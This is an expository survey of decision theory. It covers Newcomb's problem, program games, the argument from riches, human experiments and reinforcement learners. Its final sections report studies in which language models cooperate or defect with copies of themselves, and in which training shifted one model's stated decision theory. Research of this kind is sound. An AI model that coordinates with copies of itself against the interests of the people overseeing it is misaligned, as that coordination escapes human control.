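The experiment provides little evidence about cooperation in a single game, because over ten rounds a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The decline in code-reading suggests that the agents relied mainly on such rewards and punishments.

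### Choosing a program and choosing an act

In a program game, a causal player has a straightforward reason to submit a program that cooperates. The other program will read hers before it moves, so her choice of program causes its response. Her payoffs for four possible programs are:

| Her program | Other submits FairBot | Other submits PrudentBot | Other submits CooperateBot | Other submits DefectBot |
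|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot is at least as good as the alternatives in every column. It beats DefectBot if there is any chance that the other player submits FairBot or PrudentBot. If she had to choose between FairBot and DefectBot, she should submit FairBot as long as the other player is more likely to submit one of the two conditional cooperators than CooperateBot. Evidential and timeless players who think the other's choice of program is independent of theirs do the same calculation and reach the same answer. (If she is certain that the other will submit DefectBot, she gets 1 from any program except CooperateBot, which is why mutual defection is still an equilibrium.)

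The theories disagree again if a player deliberates after the other program has read her code. Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so from a causal point of view each would do better to print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2.

Critch thinks this reasoning is misplaced. FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will, so no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. A causal agent who imagines defecting against a cooperating FairBot is considering an impossible outcome. A timeless agent lets the other program's move vary with her output, so she compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates. An evidential agent also cooperates, as long as her move is still evidence of the other program's move.

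A causal theorist can accept everything Critch says about FairBot and deny that it counts against her theory. Critch notes that each program benefits through its source code, which the other reads before either decides. The causal theorist can therefore credit the whole benefit to the earlier choice of program, just as she does when she recommends binding oneself before a prediction. If she could change her answer after FairBot had finished its proof, she would defect and get 3. But FairBot would then have read code that didn't determine what she did, which is the undetectable replacement that Duclaux and colleagues describe.

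If the code does determine her answer, and it has her apply causal decision theory when she prints, she defects. A FairBot that can prove this, or a program that simulates her code, will predict her defection and nearly always defect as well. So a causal theorist who expects to face such programs wouldn't submit one that reasons as she does.

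## Whether better results show which rule is right

A causal theorist who would write a different rule into her program seems to admit that her own rule costs her money. One-boxers have long made this complaint about Newcomb's problem as a taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price:

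1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. Decision theorists agree on these figures but disagree about whether they show which choice is rational.

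### What each player could have had

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had made the same point earlier, and James Joyce later defended CDT along similar lines. On this view, a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, and a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only the opaque box.

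Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), compares the predictor to an observer who fills the opaque box only for people he judges to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes. Even an evidential agent takes both boxes here, since she knows her own eye color. A one-boxer will object that eye color has nothing to do with how people decide. Wells therefore imagines a predictor who scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, and that is as settled as eye color by the time of the choice.

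Lewis wondered whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor *could* reward irrationality, and concluded, with regret, that they needn't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxers can expect the million, so one-boxing is the better news and EDT recommends it. The same contradiction arises if EDT condemns two-boxing. If the two acts tie, EDT condemns neither, so the predictor never leaves the million and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which breaks the tie. An evidential agent can therefore never expect the choice she considers irrational to bring the greater reward. Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, also holds that it doesn't settle the debate.

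Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, traces the disagreement to what counts as facing the same choice. Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is better given what is in the box, but considers this irrelevant because he compares people who have the same information. Schwarz compares people who have the same things in their boxes. Functional decision theorists compare everyone in the same kind of problem, whatever they see.

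| Compare people with the same | Better off in Newcomb's problem | Better off with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Box contents | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Kind of problem | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz admits that he can't defend his way of sorting without assuming his own theory, but he thinks the others can't either.

### Evidential agents who end up poorer

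Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in 2008 that was meant to turn the taunt against EDT. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and an agent must bet on one team before each game:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. If she is going to win, betting on the Red Sox earns her $2, while betting on the Yankees earns $1. If she is going to lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. An evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game. Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

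In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price object that the case is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Those who bet on the Red Sox do better both among people who hear "you will win" and among people who hear "you will lose". Wells adds that a causal agent wouldn't reliably earn the 70 cents. Once she hears that she will lose, expecting to bet on the Yankees gives her a reason to think that the Red Sox will win, so she wants to switch and, like the traveler in Damascus, has no stable choice.

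Wells built a better case. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which is worth −$2,000. A predictor, whom she believes to be perfect, has forecast whether she will pay. He turned a light on if the box held the check and he expected her to take it for free, and off if it held the bill and he expected her to pay. In the other two cases he tossed a coin to set the light. Once she has seen the light, her evidential values are:

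| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | About −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | About $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, paying shows that the predictor expected her to pay, and given that prediction, the light could be on only if the box held the check. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill. So she pays whether the light is on or off. Before looking, she would rather not pay in either case, so she would accept an offer to choose without seeing the light for a $2,000 fee. She then takes the box for free and, after the fee, loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of getting the check, so worse opportunities don't explain the evidential agents' losses.

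Weatherson reports Ahmed's reply that the two agents aren't in the same position when they hear about the fee, because each knows which rule she will follow later. But the agents in Newcomb's problem also differ in what they expect: a causal agent expects an empty box, and an evidential agent expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original taunt fails as well.

Weatherson's own example avoids the issue. A fair coin lands where only the chooser can see it, and she announces "up" or "down". A demon, who has already predicted her plan for each result, then guesses how the coin landed. If the announcement tells him nothing or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

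| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidential agent expects 44 from "down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly. She expects 34 from "up", because he will have foreseen her saying "up" after both results and will guess at random. So she says "down". But this plan also reveals heads to the demon, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. Some versions of CDT, including one by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, recommend saying "up" after tails as well. The demon then guesses at random, so their followers average 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

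If the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, evidential agents would average more than Gallow's agents, even though the part of the game where the two theories disagree would be unchanged. Weatherson concludes that neither kind of theorist should use average riches to choose between the two. The averages show which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, but under both theories, the right act depends only on what can still happen.

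### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can at least say that they never gave any money away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where they do give money away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and he can't randomize his choice in a way that she can't foresee.

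Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding money, so buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential agent refuses. A causal agent uses his credences about the boxes as they stand. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box holds $3, and his credences that each box is full must add up to at least 1. At least one of those credences is therefore 1/2 or more, and he values buying that box at no less than:

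0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys, and loses $0.25 on average. More deliberation doesn't help, because even if he ends up undecided between the boxes, he still values each at $1.50 or more. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75.

Sellers have a reason to seek out causal buyers, so this case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem on the grounds that one will never meet such a predictor. And because the buyer could have refused both boxes, the defense that he did as well as his situation allowed also fails. Suppose he is equally likely to choose either box, and that whenever the seller is wrong, she has predicted he would buy the other box. Of the buyers who face an empty first box and a full second one, three-quarters buy the empty one, and on average they all lose $0.25 each. Anyone who refused the same two boxes would lose nothing. Causal buyers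 therefore do worse than refusers even by Schwarz's standard, which compares people whose boxes have the same contents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. If the buyer can't bind himself to refuse on Tuesday, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

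One possible reply for causal theorists is that nobody could predict them well enough, but the seller needs only slightly better than even odds. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. A causal buyer would value at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would be worth $0.945 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

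A buyer with an unpredictable coin could use it to choose a box at random and make a profit on average. But ordinary CDT never requires him to toss the coin, and the seller can change the game by leaving both boxes empty if she expects him to toss it. A ratifiability test doesn't help in the changed game, because no option passes it.

Another reply is to modify CDT so that an agent follows the policy he would have chosen, using CDT, before his first decision. This prevents the certain loss on Monday, but not the average loss when there is only Tuesday's sale. It also makes later choices depend on trivial earlier ones. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under the modified rule, he takes one box because he had a decision to make before the examination. If he had not faced that earlier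 decision, he would take both.

A more promising reply is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each box. He might consider one set of credences on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worse. He would then refuse both boxes, but he would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is better whatever the opaque box contains. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but they allow for this modification. Their case is strong evidence against maximizing causal expected value with precise credences, but weaker evidence against two-boxing, because neither purchase dominates refusing.

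### Problems that punish a particular rule

Anyone can make a theory look bad by penalizing its followers. Schwarz imagines a dinner where people known to endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people known to endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. No theory gets the best results in every problem because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, every theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people for using that rival.

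Timeless theorists therefore limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which payoffs depend on what agents decide, or would decide, but not on how they reach the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor leaves a million for anyone he expects to one-box, even someone who would do so out of superstition. The sale of the two boxes is also fair, unlike the dinner, so defenders of CDT can't blame its losses there on an unfair problem. XOR blackmail, where EDT loses, is fair too.

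Schwarz's Procreation case tests this restriction. An agent who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, an essay written against FDT as part of a long online exchange, discusses whether the case is unfair.

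To illustrate with invented numbers, let a happy childless life be worth 100, a miserable life with children 20, and not existing 0. Suppose that if FDT recommended against having children, the functional agent would have only a 10% chance of existing. She then values a recommendation against children at 0.1 × 100 = 10 and a recommendation for them at 20, so she has children and is miserable. A causal agent whose father followed FDT also exists, because FDT recommended that he have children, but she has none herself and gets 100.

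A defender of FDT can object that the case is unfair, because the father follows FDT whichever theory his child follows. A functional agent's existence therefore depends on what her own theory recommends, while a causal agent benefits from a theory she doesn't follow. If each father instead followed the same theory as his child, causal fathers would refuse to have children, and causal agents would average 10 while functional agents got 20.

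That is a reasonable complaint about using the original case to compare averages. But it doesn't answer Schwarz's question about the woman who faces the choice. She already exists, and having children will make her life worse. The fairness condition also isn't neutral between the theories, because it allows payoffs to depend on what an agent *would* decide in situations that never arise. Causal theorists don't think an agent is responsible for those payoffs, and this is what they and the timeless theorists disagree about.

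### What would happen if everyone adopted a rule

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander asks which rule a policy-maker should promote, for example through education, to give people the highest average payoff. This differs from comparing people who already follow each rule, who may also differ in other ways that the predictor has noticed.

Let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Assuming that the agents' beliefs are accurate and that EDT recommends one-boxing, switching everyone to CDT gains each person x and costs each person zΔ on average. CDT therefore does better when:

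Δ < x/z = 0.001

Suppose the predictor bases his forecast only on age, sex and schooling. Adopting a new rule changes none of these, so Δ is zero and causal agents average $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor was before the change. But if he also uses eye movements or brain activity that reflect the new rule, Δ may be large. If Δ is 0.8, evidential agents average $799,000 more. The evidential calculation in Newcomb's problem also has a threshold of 0.001, but it applies to how much an individual's choice reveals about the forecast, whereas Sjölander's threshold applies to how much changing the rule would change the forecast.

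He extends the result to probabilistic rules, which have people take both boxes with probability p. Let q(p) be the chance that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing. The average payoff is:

xp + z(1 − q(p))

Raising p slightly adds x times the increase in p to the expected payoff and subtracts z times the resulting rise in q. If the slope of q is less than x/z for every p, always taking both boxes is best. If the slope is greater than x/z for every p, always taking one box is best. Otherwise, according to Sjölander, the best rule is to randomize with the p at which the slope of q equals x/z.

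That last condition isn't enough, because such a point can also be the worst choice. Suppose the large prize is only $2,000, so x/z is 1/2:

| Predictor's response | Where the slope is 1/2 | Average there | Average if p = 0 | Average if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = p² | p = 1/4 | $2,125 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| q = 2p − p² | p = 3/4 | $875 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Randomizing helps with the predictor in the top row because he hardly reacts to a small chance of two-boxing. The predictor in the bottom row reacts sharply to it, so a rule that randomizes at p = 3/4 does worse than one-boxing or two-boxing for certain. The condition identifies a maximum only if q gets steeper as p rises. The analysis doesn't cover Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty if he expects any randomizing, because his response jumps instead of rising smoothly.

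### Acts, policies and rules

The argument from riches can be about the best act, the best policy or the best rule to have. The best act is the one to choose now, with the boxes already in place. The best policy is the plan with the highest expected payoff, as calculated before the prediction. The best rule to have is the one that does best across the problems an agent is likely to meet, including those where people respond to the rule.

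Causal theorists can agree that one-boxing is the best policy in Newcomb's problem and still say that two-boxing is the best act. Evidential theorists have to make the same distinction in Wells's coin case, where the best policy is to look at the light and take the box for free, but an agent who has seen the light thinks it best to pay. So neither can treat a policy's success as proof that the corresponding act is best without undermining her own theory in another case. Sjölander's result is about rules, and which rule does best depends on the predictors in the population. Schwarz's dinner guests would benefit from having CDT as their rule, but the menu is no evidence that CDT is true.

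Updateless theorists can use the argument from riches more consistently because they think an act is rational if the best policy includes it. Weatherson explicitly exempts theories of this general kind from his criticism. But the argument can't establish that connection between acts and policies, because a causal or evidential theorist can accept every figure for average winnings and still reject the connection.

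The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tried to connect them within CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1978, as he recalls in *Dependency Equilibria*, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal theorists should take one box. In an ordinary causal model, the agent sets her act freely and nothing causes it. Spohn's "reflexive" model also represents how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act. If those states also cause the forecast, being the kind of decision-maker who takes one box helps to fill the opaque box, so causal reasoning can favor one-boxing. He defends drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle in the same way.

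Neal objects that this dates the decision too early. On his reading, Spohn holds that a person has in effect decided before the forecast, even if she first considers the question afterwards, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. Neal answers that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. If the predictor correctly foresaw the change of mind, Spohn can say that the states which led the person to reconsider also caused the forecast. But a two-boxer will reply that the person can't change those earlier states now, any more than she can change what is in the box.

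## What people and learning systems choose in these problems

Surveys and experiments can show how people reason about these problems and which habits trial and error strengthens in a machine. Evidential and timeless players need to know this because their best choice depends on how closely other agents' choices follow theirs. The results can't show which rule is rational, because most people may reason badly and a training method may reward a habit for reasons unrelated to good decisions.

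### Who takes one box

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 40% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and about 31% one-boxing. The rest were unsure, didn't know the problem or held some other view. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* compares these figures with three older results from outside the profession. Of 652 readers who responded to Gardner's column, 483 (74%) said they would take one box. MacCrimmon and Larson found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants in 1979, and the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found 26 among 40 (65%) in 1992.

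None of these results is very strong evidence about people in general. Gardner's readers chose to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. The other two groups were small. A result of 26 out of 40 is compatible with a true share from about half to four-fifths.

Some participants may also have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Anyone who believes this should take one box even under CDT, so their choice doesn't reveal which rule they follow. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out by replacing the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program that made its forecasts from a database compiled beforehand. Most people still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the past without believing that they can. This diagnosis assumes that people have a reason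 to leave the thousand behind only if doing so affects what is in the box. Evidential theorists deny that assumption.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies. Most participants took one box in the first study, but most took both boxes in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation. The paper suggests that this precaution explains the difference. If so, some of the one-boxers in earlier studies may have been causal reasoners who believed their choice could affect the past.

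The two-boxers in these studies didn't reason quite as causal theorists do, either. According to Joyce, a two-boxer should be pleased to learn that she had taken one box, since she would probably be rich, but should still think it was the wrong choice. One can test this by asking people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. The two-boxers didn't distinguish between good news and good choices. They may simply have found the dominance argument convincing.

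### Prisoners who don't know the other's move

Shafir and Tversky also studied the prisoner's dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Many of their participants defected both when they knew the other player had defected and when they knew he had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know his choice.

This seems to violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If someone prefers an option both when she knows that an event has happened and when she knows that it hasn't, she should also prefer it when she doesn't know. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, the companion paper, Tversky and Shafir suggest that people have one reason for an option if the event happened and a different reason if it didn't. When they don't know whether it happened, they may feel that they have no clear reason for the option and choose something else.

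However, an evidential player would behave this way too. Once she knows the other player's move, she defects, because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever he did. If she doesn't know his move, she cooperates as long as she thinks their choices are likely enough to match. The sure-thing principle, like dominance, is reliable for her only if the states are independent of her act.

Kindness is a less likely explanation, because a kind player would have most reason to cooperate when she knew the other player had cooperated. But Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern in a gamble to which the evidential explanation doesn't apply. Participants imagined they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. They wanted to play again if they knew they had won or knew they had lost, but were less interested if they didn't know. Agreeing to play again is no evidence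 about the first result, so at least some of the effect seems to come from a failure to think through the possibilities. To find out how much of the cooperation comes from evidential reasoning, researchers would also have to ask players how likely they thought the other player was to choose as they did.

### Drivers who really forget

The absent-minded driver is harder to test, because the experimenter has to make people forget. In 2002, Huck and Müller instead tested Gilboa's two-person version, in which two partners share the payoff and each decides at one exit without knowing which. Players approximated the equilibrium in which both randomize when partners changed between games, but fixed pairs learned to have one partner always leave and the other always continue, which a single forgetful driver could not do.

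Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, found a way to make individual people forget. They gave 54 students handheld computers in noisy places such as the student union. Every five seconds the screen showed a new road map with three payoffs, and the student had to choose "exit" or "stay" while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second to the second. In a later memory test, students recognized an average of 7.53 maps out of 14, when guessing would have given 7.

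One map paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end of the road, which is the original driver's problem with a dollar added to each payoff. The students chose as follows:

| First time they saw the map | Second time: exit | Second time: stay |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 51% | 14% |
| Stay | 14% | 22% |

At the first exit, 65% of the students left the road, although the best plan is to leave there only a third of the time. In a later planning phase, the students made one choice for both exits. On this map, 54% of them planned to stay on the road but had earlier left at the first exit.

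The table also supports evidential drivers' assumption that a choice at one exit is evidence about the choice at the other. About 73% of the students made the same choice both times, even though they could hardly remember having seen the map. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 55% would have done so. Part of the difference may be that some people like to exit and others don't.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, point out a flaw in the comparison between planning and acting. Students who were planning had to make the same choice, "exit" or "stay", for both exits, while those on the road could choose differently each time. Because the two phases offered different options, a difference in behavior doesn't necessarily show inconsistency.

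In their own experiment, 144 students in Jena set probabilities in two stages by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". They first planned for 56 maps, filling one urn for both exits. Then they saw each map twice, mixed in with others, and filled an urn each time. There was no time limit. For half of the students, the experiment relied on the number of maps, 144 screens in all, to make them forget. For the other half, the computer randomly decided which of the two urns applied to which exit, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. Some students in each half also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

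Ten maps had their best payoff at the second exit. For one of these, with the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, the best plan is to continue with probability 67%. The average choices were:

| Version | Planned chance of continuing | Chance set on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Many maps, no guess | 77% | 53% |
| Many maps, with guess | 78% | 44% |
| Random exit, no guess | 80% | 76% |
| Random exit, with guess | 74% | 69% |

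On all ten maps and in all four versions, the students were less likely to continue when on the road than in their plans. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. Piccione and Rubinstein predicted a difference in this direction. The 44% in the second row happens to equal the 4/9 at which a driver settles if he thinks he controls the later exit too, but the other three rows don't fit 4/9.

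Memory might explain part of the shift, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. A driver who knew where he was would always continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which averages to continuing 50% of the time, so even a little recall could lower the 77% figure. But Levati and colleagues estimate that students recognized a repeated map only 2% to 3% of the time. In four of the ten maps, the students had planned to continue less than half the time, so recall should have raised the figure, but it fell. The order of the phases doesn't seem to explain the shift either, since Deck and Sarangi's students planned last and Levati and colleagues' students planned first.

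The students' guesses suggest another cause. When the computer assigned the exits at random, a guess was no better than chance. Yet on the map with the driver's payoffs, students continued with probability 75% if they had guessed "first exit" and 59% if they had guessed "second". They seem to have acted partly as if they knew where they were. None of the theories of the driver recommends this, so the experiment shows only that people depart from their plans in the direction Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts, not that they follow the calculation.

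### What trial and error rewards

A machine can learn to choose without being given a decision rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. A *value-based* learner keeps a running estimate of each action's average reward and favors the action with the highest estimate.

James Bell and colleagues studied such learners in 2021 in environments where the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts. They proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and that it may never reach the best one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, summarize the result and use a small Newcomb problem that makes it easy to see why. The clear box holds $1 and the opaque box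 $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box, but can't foresee which act the agent will draw. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the chance of a full box is 0.1 + 0.8p, and the average rewards are:

| Chance of taking one box | Reward from one box | Reward from both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.60 | 9.60 | 8.65 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
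| 0.05 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.35 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the policy. A learner that keeps trying both acts will learn this and take both boxes more often, which empties the opaque box and reduces the reward for each act. It ends up near the bottom row, although it would have earned most by staying in the top row. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, as it is for a causal agent who deliberates.

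The outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the forecast matched the act itself 90% of the time, including acts the learner tried at random, one-boxing would earn $9 on average and two-boxing $2, so the same learner would settle on one-boxing. Its estimates reflect how each act affects its reward while its policy stays nearly the same, and they need not lead it to the choice CDT recommends.

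In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. A learner that always chooses the city with the higher estimated reward can keep switching between them, because each city starts to yield low rewards once the learner goes there regularly.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that avoids this by comparing whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents who can't assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about. Where it has no probabilities, the agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the small Newcomb problem, it took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. This threshold is correct, since switching from two boxes to one costs $1 and raises the chance of the $10 by 2α − 1, where α is the accuracy.

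The agent had nothing to learn, however, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its caution about worst cases also made no difference, since only one environment was possible. They acknowledge that an evidential agent with the same information would also take one box, but they think it would do so for the wrong reason.

Infra-Bayesianism is more distinctive in how the agent updates. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in them, so that its later choices agree with its original plan. This resembles the updateless treatment of the counterfactual mugging. The Newcomb experiment doesn't test this way of updating, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

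### What language models answer

Language models learn from text that includes the debate over Newcomb's problem, and in 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to ask them about it. All sides agree on the answers to the *capability* questions, such as what an evidential agent would do in a given case, while the theories disagree on the *attitude* questions, such as what one *should* do in that case. The distinction matters because a model that takes both boxes may be following CDT or may have misunderstood the problem.

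The set has 130 attitude questions, and each answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favor EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic observed the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But researchers recently asked two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, and both chose FDT in all 100 attempts. If the attitude questions only ask about cases where FDT and EDT agree, they wouldn't reveal a preference for FDT over EDT.

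These answers are weak evidence about which theory is true. A more capable model's answers may reflect either a better grasp of the arguments, or the views of the people who write most about such problems.

### Training a model against copies of itself

In August 2026, researchers showed that training can change these attitudes. They had Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, play a prisoner's dilemma against other instances of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2.

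For each of 32 versions of the story, they sampled 16 answers at a time. They graded each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and then reinforced it according to how far this grade was above or below the group's average. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, for example, the grades are:

- cooperating: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47
- defecting: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60
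- group average: 0.75

Training therefore makes defection more likely. A defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's, however many answers in the group defect. If all 16 cooperate, there is no difference to reinforce, but the first answer that defects gets a large reward. Reasoning alike raises everyone's grade when it leads everyone to cooperate, but subtracting the group's average removes this shared gain. It leaves the gain from defecting while the other answers stay the same, which is the gain a causal agent considers.

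After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Kimi never answered that it is irrational to cooperate with a twin before training, but did so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. Its new view was apparently not very settled, because when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it answered "no" all 20 times, as it had before training.

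The researchers wanted to show that such an effect is possible, and they chose a setting where observing it would take few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games like this one. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, and other training might easily cancel it.

The grading also changes the game. If an answer's success is its grade relative to the group, identical answers all score zero whether they cooperate or defect, and a lone cooperator scores below average, so even a timeless player would have no reason to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to defect in a contest that rewards defection and then defend CDT in unrelated discussions. It doesn't show that causal reasoning does better in the original dilemma, where members of a group that always cooperates get 1 each and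 members of a group that always defects get 0.

### Models that are told how similar they are

Kimi K2.6 was also one of nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested without further training. They told each model it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against another agent, gave it a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each score.

When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Kimi, always defected at 0% similarity and had switched to always cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity but in none at 100%, a pattern that fits no standard theory.

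A second language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. This suggests that the models cooperated mostly for self-interested reasons, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

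Models that used the score in a calculation usually treated it as the chance, r, that the other player would choose the same act, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is then worth 2r and defecting 1, so a player should cooperate when r is above 1/2. Lewis's threshold is 3/4 because he assumes that a player who doesn't match does the opposite.

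Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a solution concept, the similarity equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy if each other player makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps her current strategy. When b is 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1 the players must choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who stops cooperating has an expected payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least 1/2.

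However, several results suggest that the models don't treat the score purely as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was phrased in terms of differences instead of similarities. The choice of test questions used to calculate the score made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that measured only random noise.

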